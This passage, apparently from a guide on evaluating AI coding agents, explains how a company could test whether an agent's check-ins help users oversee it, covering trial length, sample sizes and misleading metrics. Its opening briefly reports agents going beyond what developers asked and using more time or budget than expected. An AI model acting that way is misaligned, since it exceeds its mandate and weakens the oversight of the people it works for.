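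The log should also mark moments when the assistant kept going but people might have wanted it to stop. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who had stepped in because an agent went beyond the request, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan. Among those who had stepped in because of time or budget, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected.

### How long to run it, and what would mislead

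A one-week trial would mostly measure people's reaction to something new. Four weeks on each version, excluding data from the first week, is a more reasonable minimum. The company should look at new and experienced users separately, because Anthropic's users were still changing their habits after hundreds of sessions. Keeping some people on each version for several more months would show whether they gradually stop reading what the agent shows them.

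The company also needs enough data to detect a change between versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in interrupts from 5% to 6% of turns, it needs about 8,000 turns with each version, and more if turns from the same person tend to be alike. Detecting a fall in serious errors from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 tasks with each version. Few companies have that many tasks, so most should also plant errors and ambiguous requests in safe copies of real projects and count how many of the planted problems people catch.

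Rates per turn can improve just because the agent stops more often. Suppose 100 tasks took one turn each and users pushed back 46 times in total, a rate of 46%. If the agent stops once in the middle of every task, there are 200 turns, and the same 46 pushbacks make a rate of 23%. Counting pushbacks per task avoids this problem.

Several other results need a second check before anyone acts on them:

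| Result | Check before calling it an improvement |
|---|---|
| Turns get longer | Did people spend less time on each finished task? |
| Interrupts fall | Do people still catch the planted errors? |
| Questions increase | How many answers changed what the agent did? |
| Pushback falls | Are people repairing the work themselves? |
| People keep more of the work | Does a blind review find fewer errors? |

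The company also has to include tasks that people abandoned. Recorded sessions in *SWE-chat* had an average success rating of 73 out of 100, but if there had also been unrecorded sessions, equal to 10% of the recorded ones, that failed completely, the true average would be about 66. If a new model becomes available during the test, the company should add it to both versions on the same day.

The online shop is too small for an experiment like this, but its manager could repeat the earlier test with known families. The manager could run it a few times with the agent waiting for approval of its matching rule and a few times without, then compare how many families the agent merged and how many minutes the manager spent.
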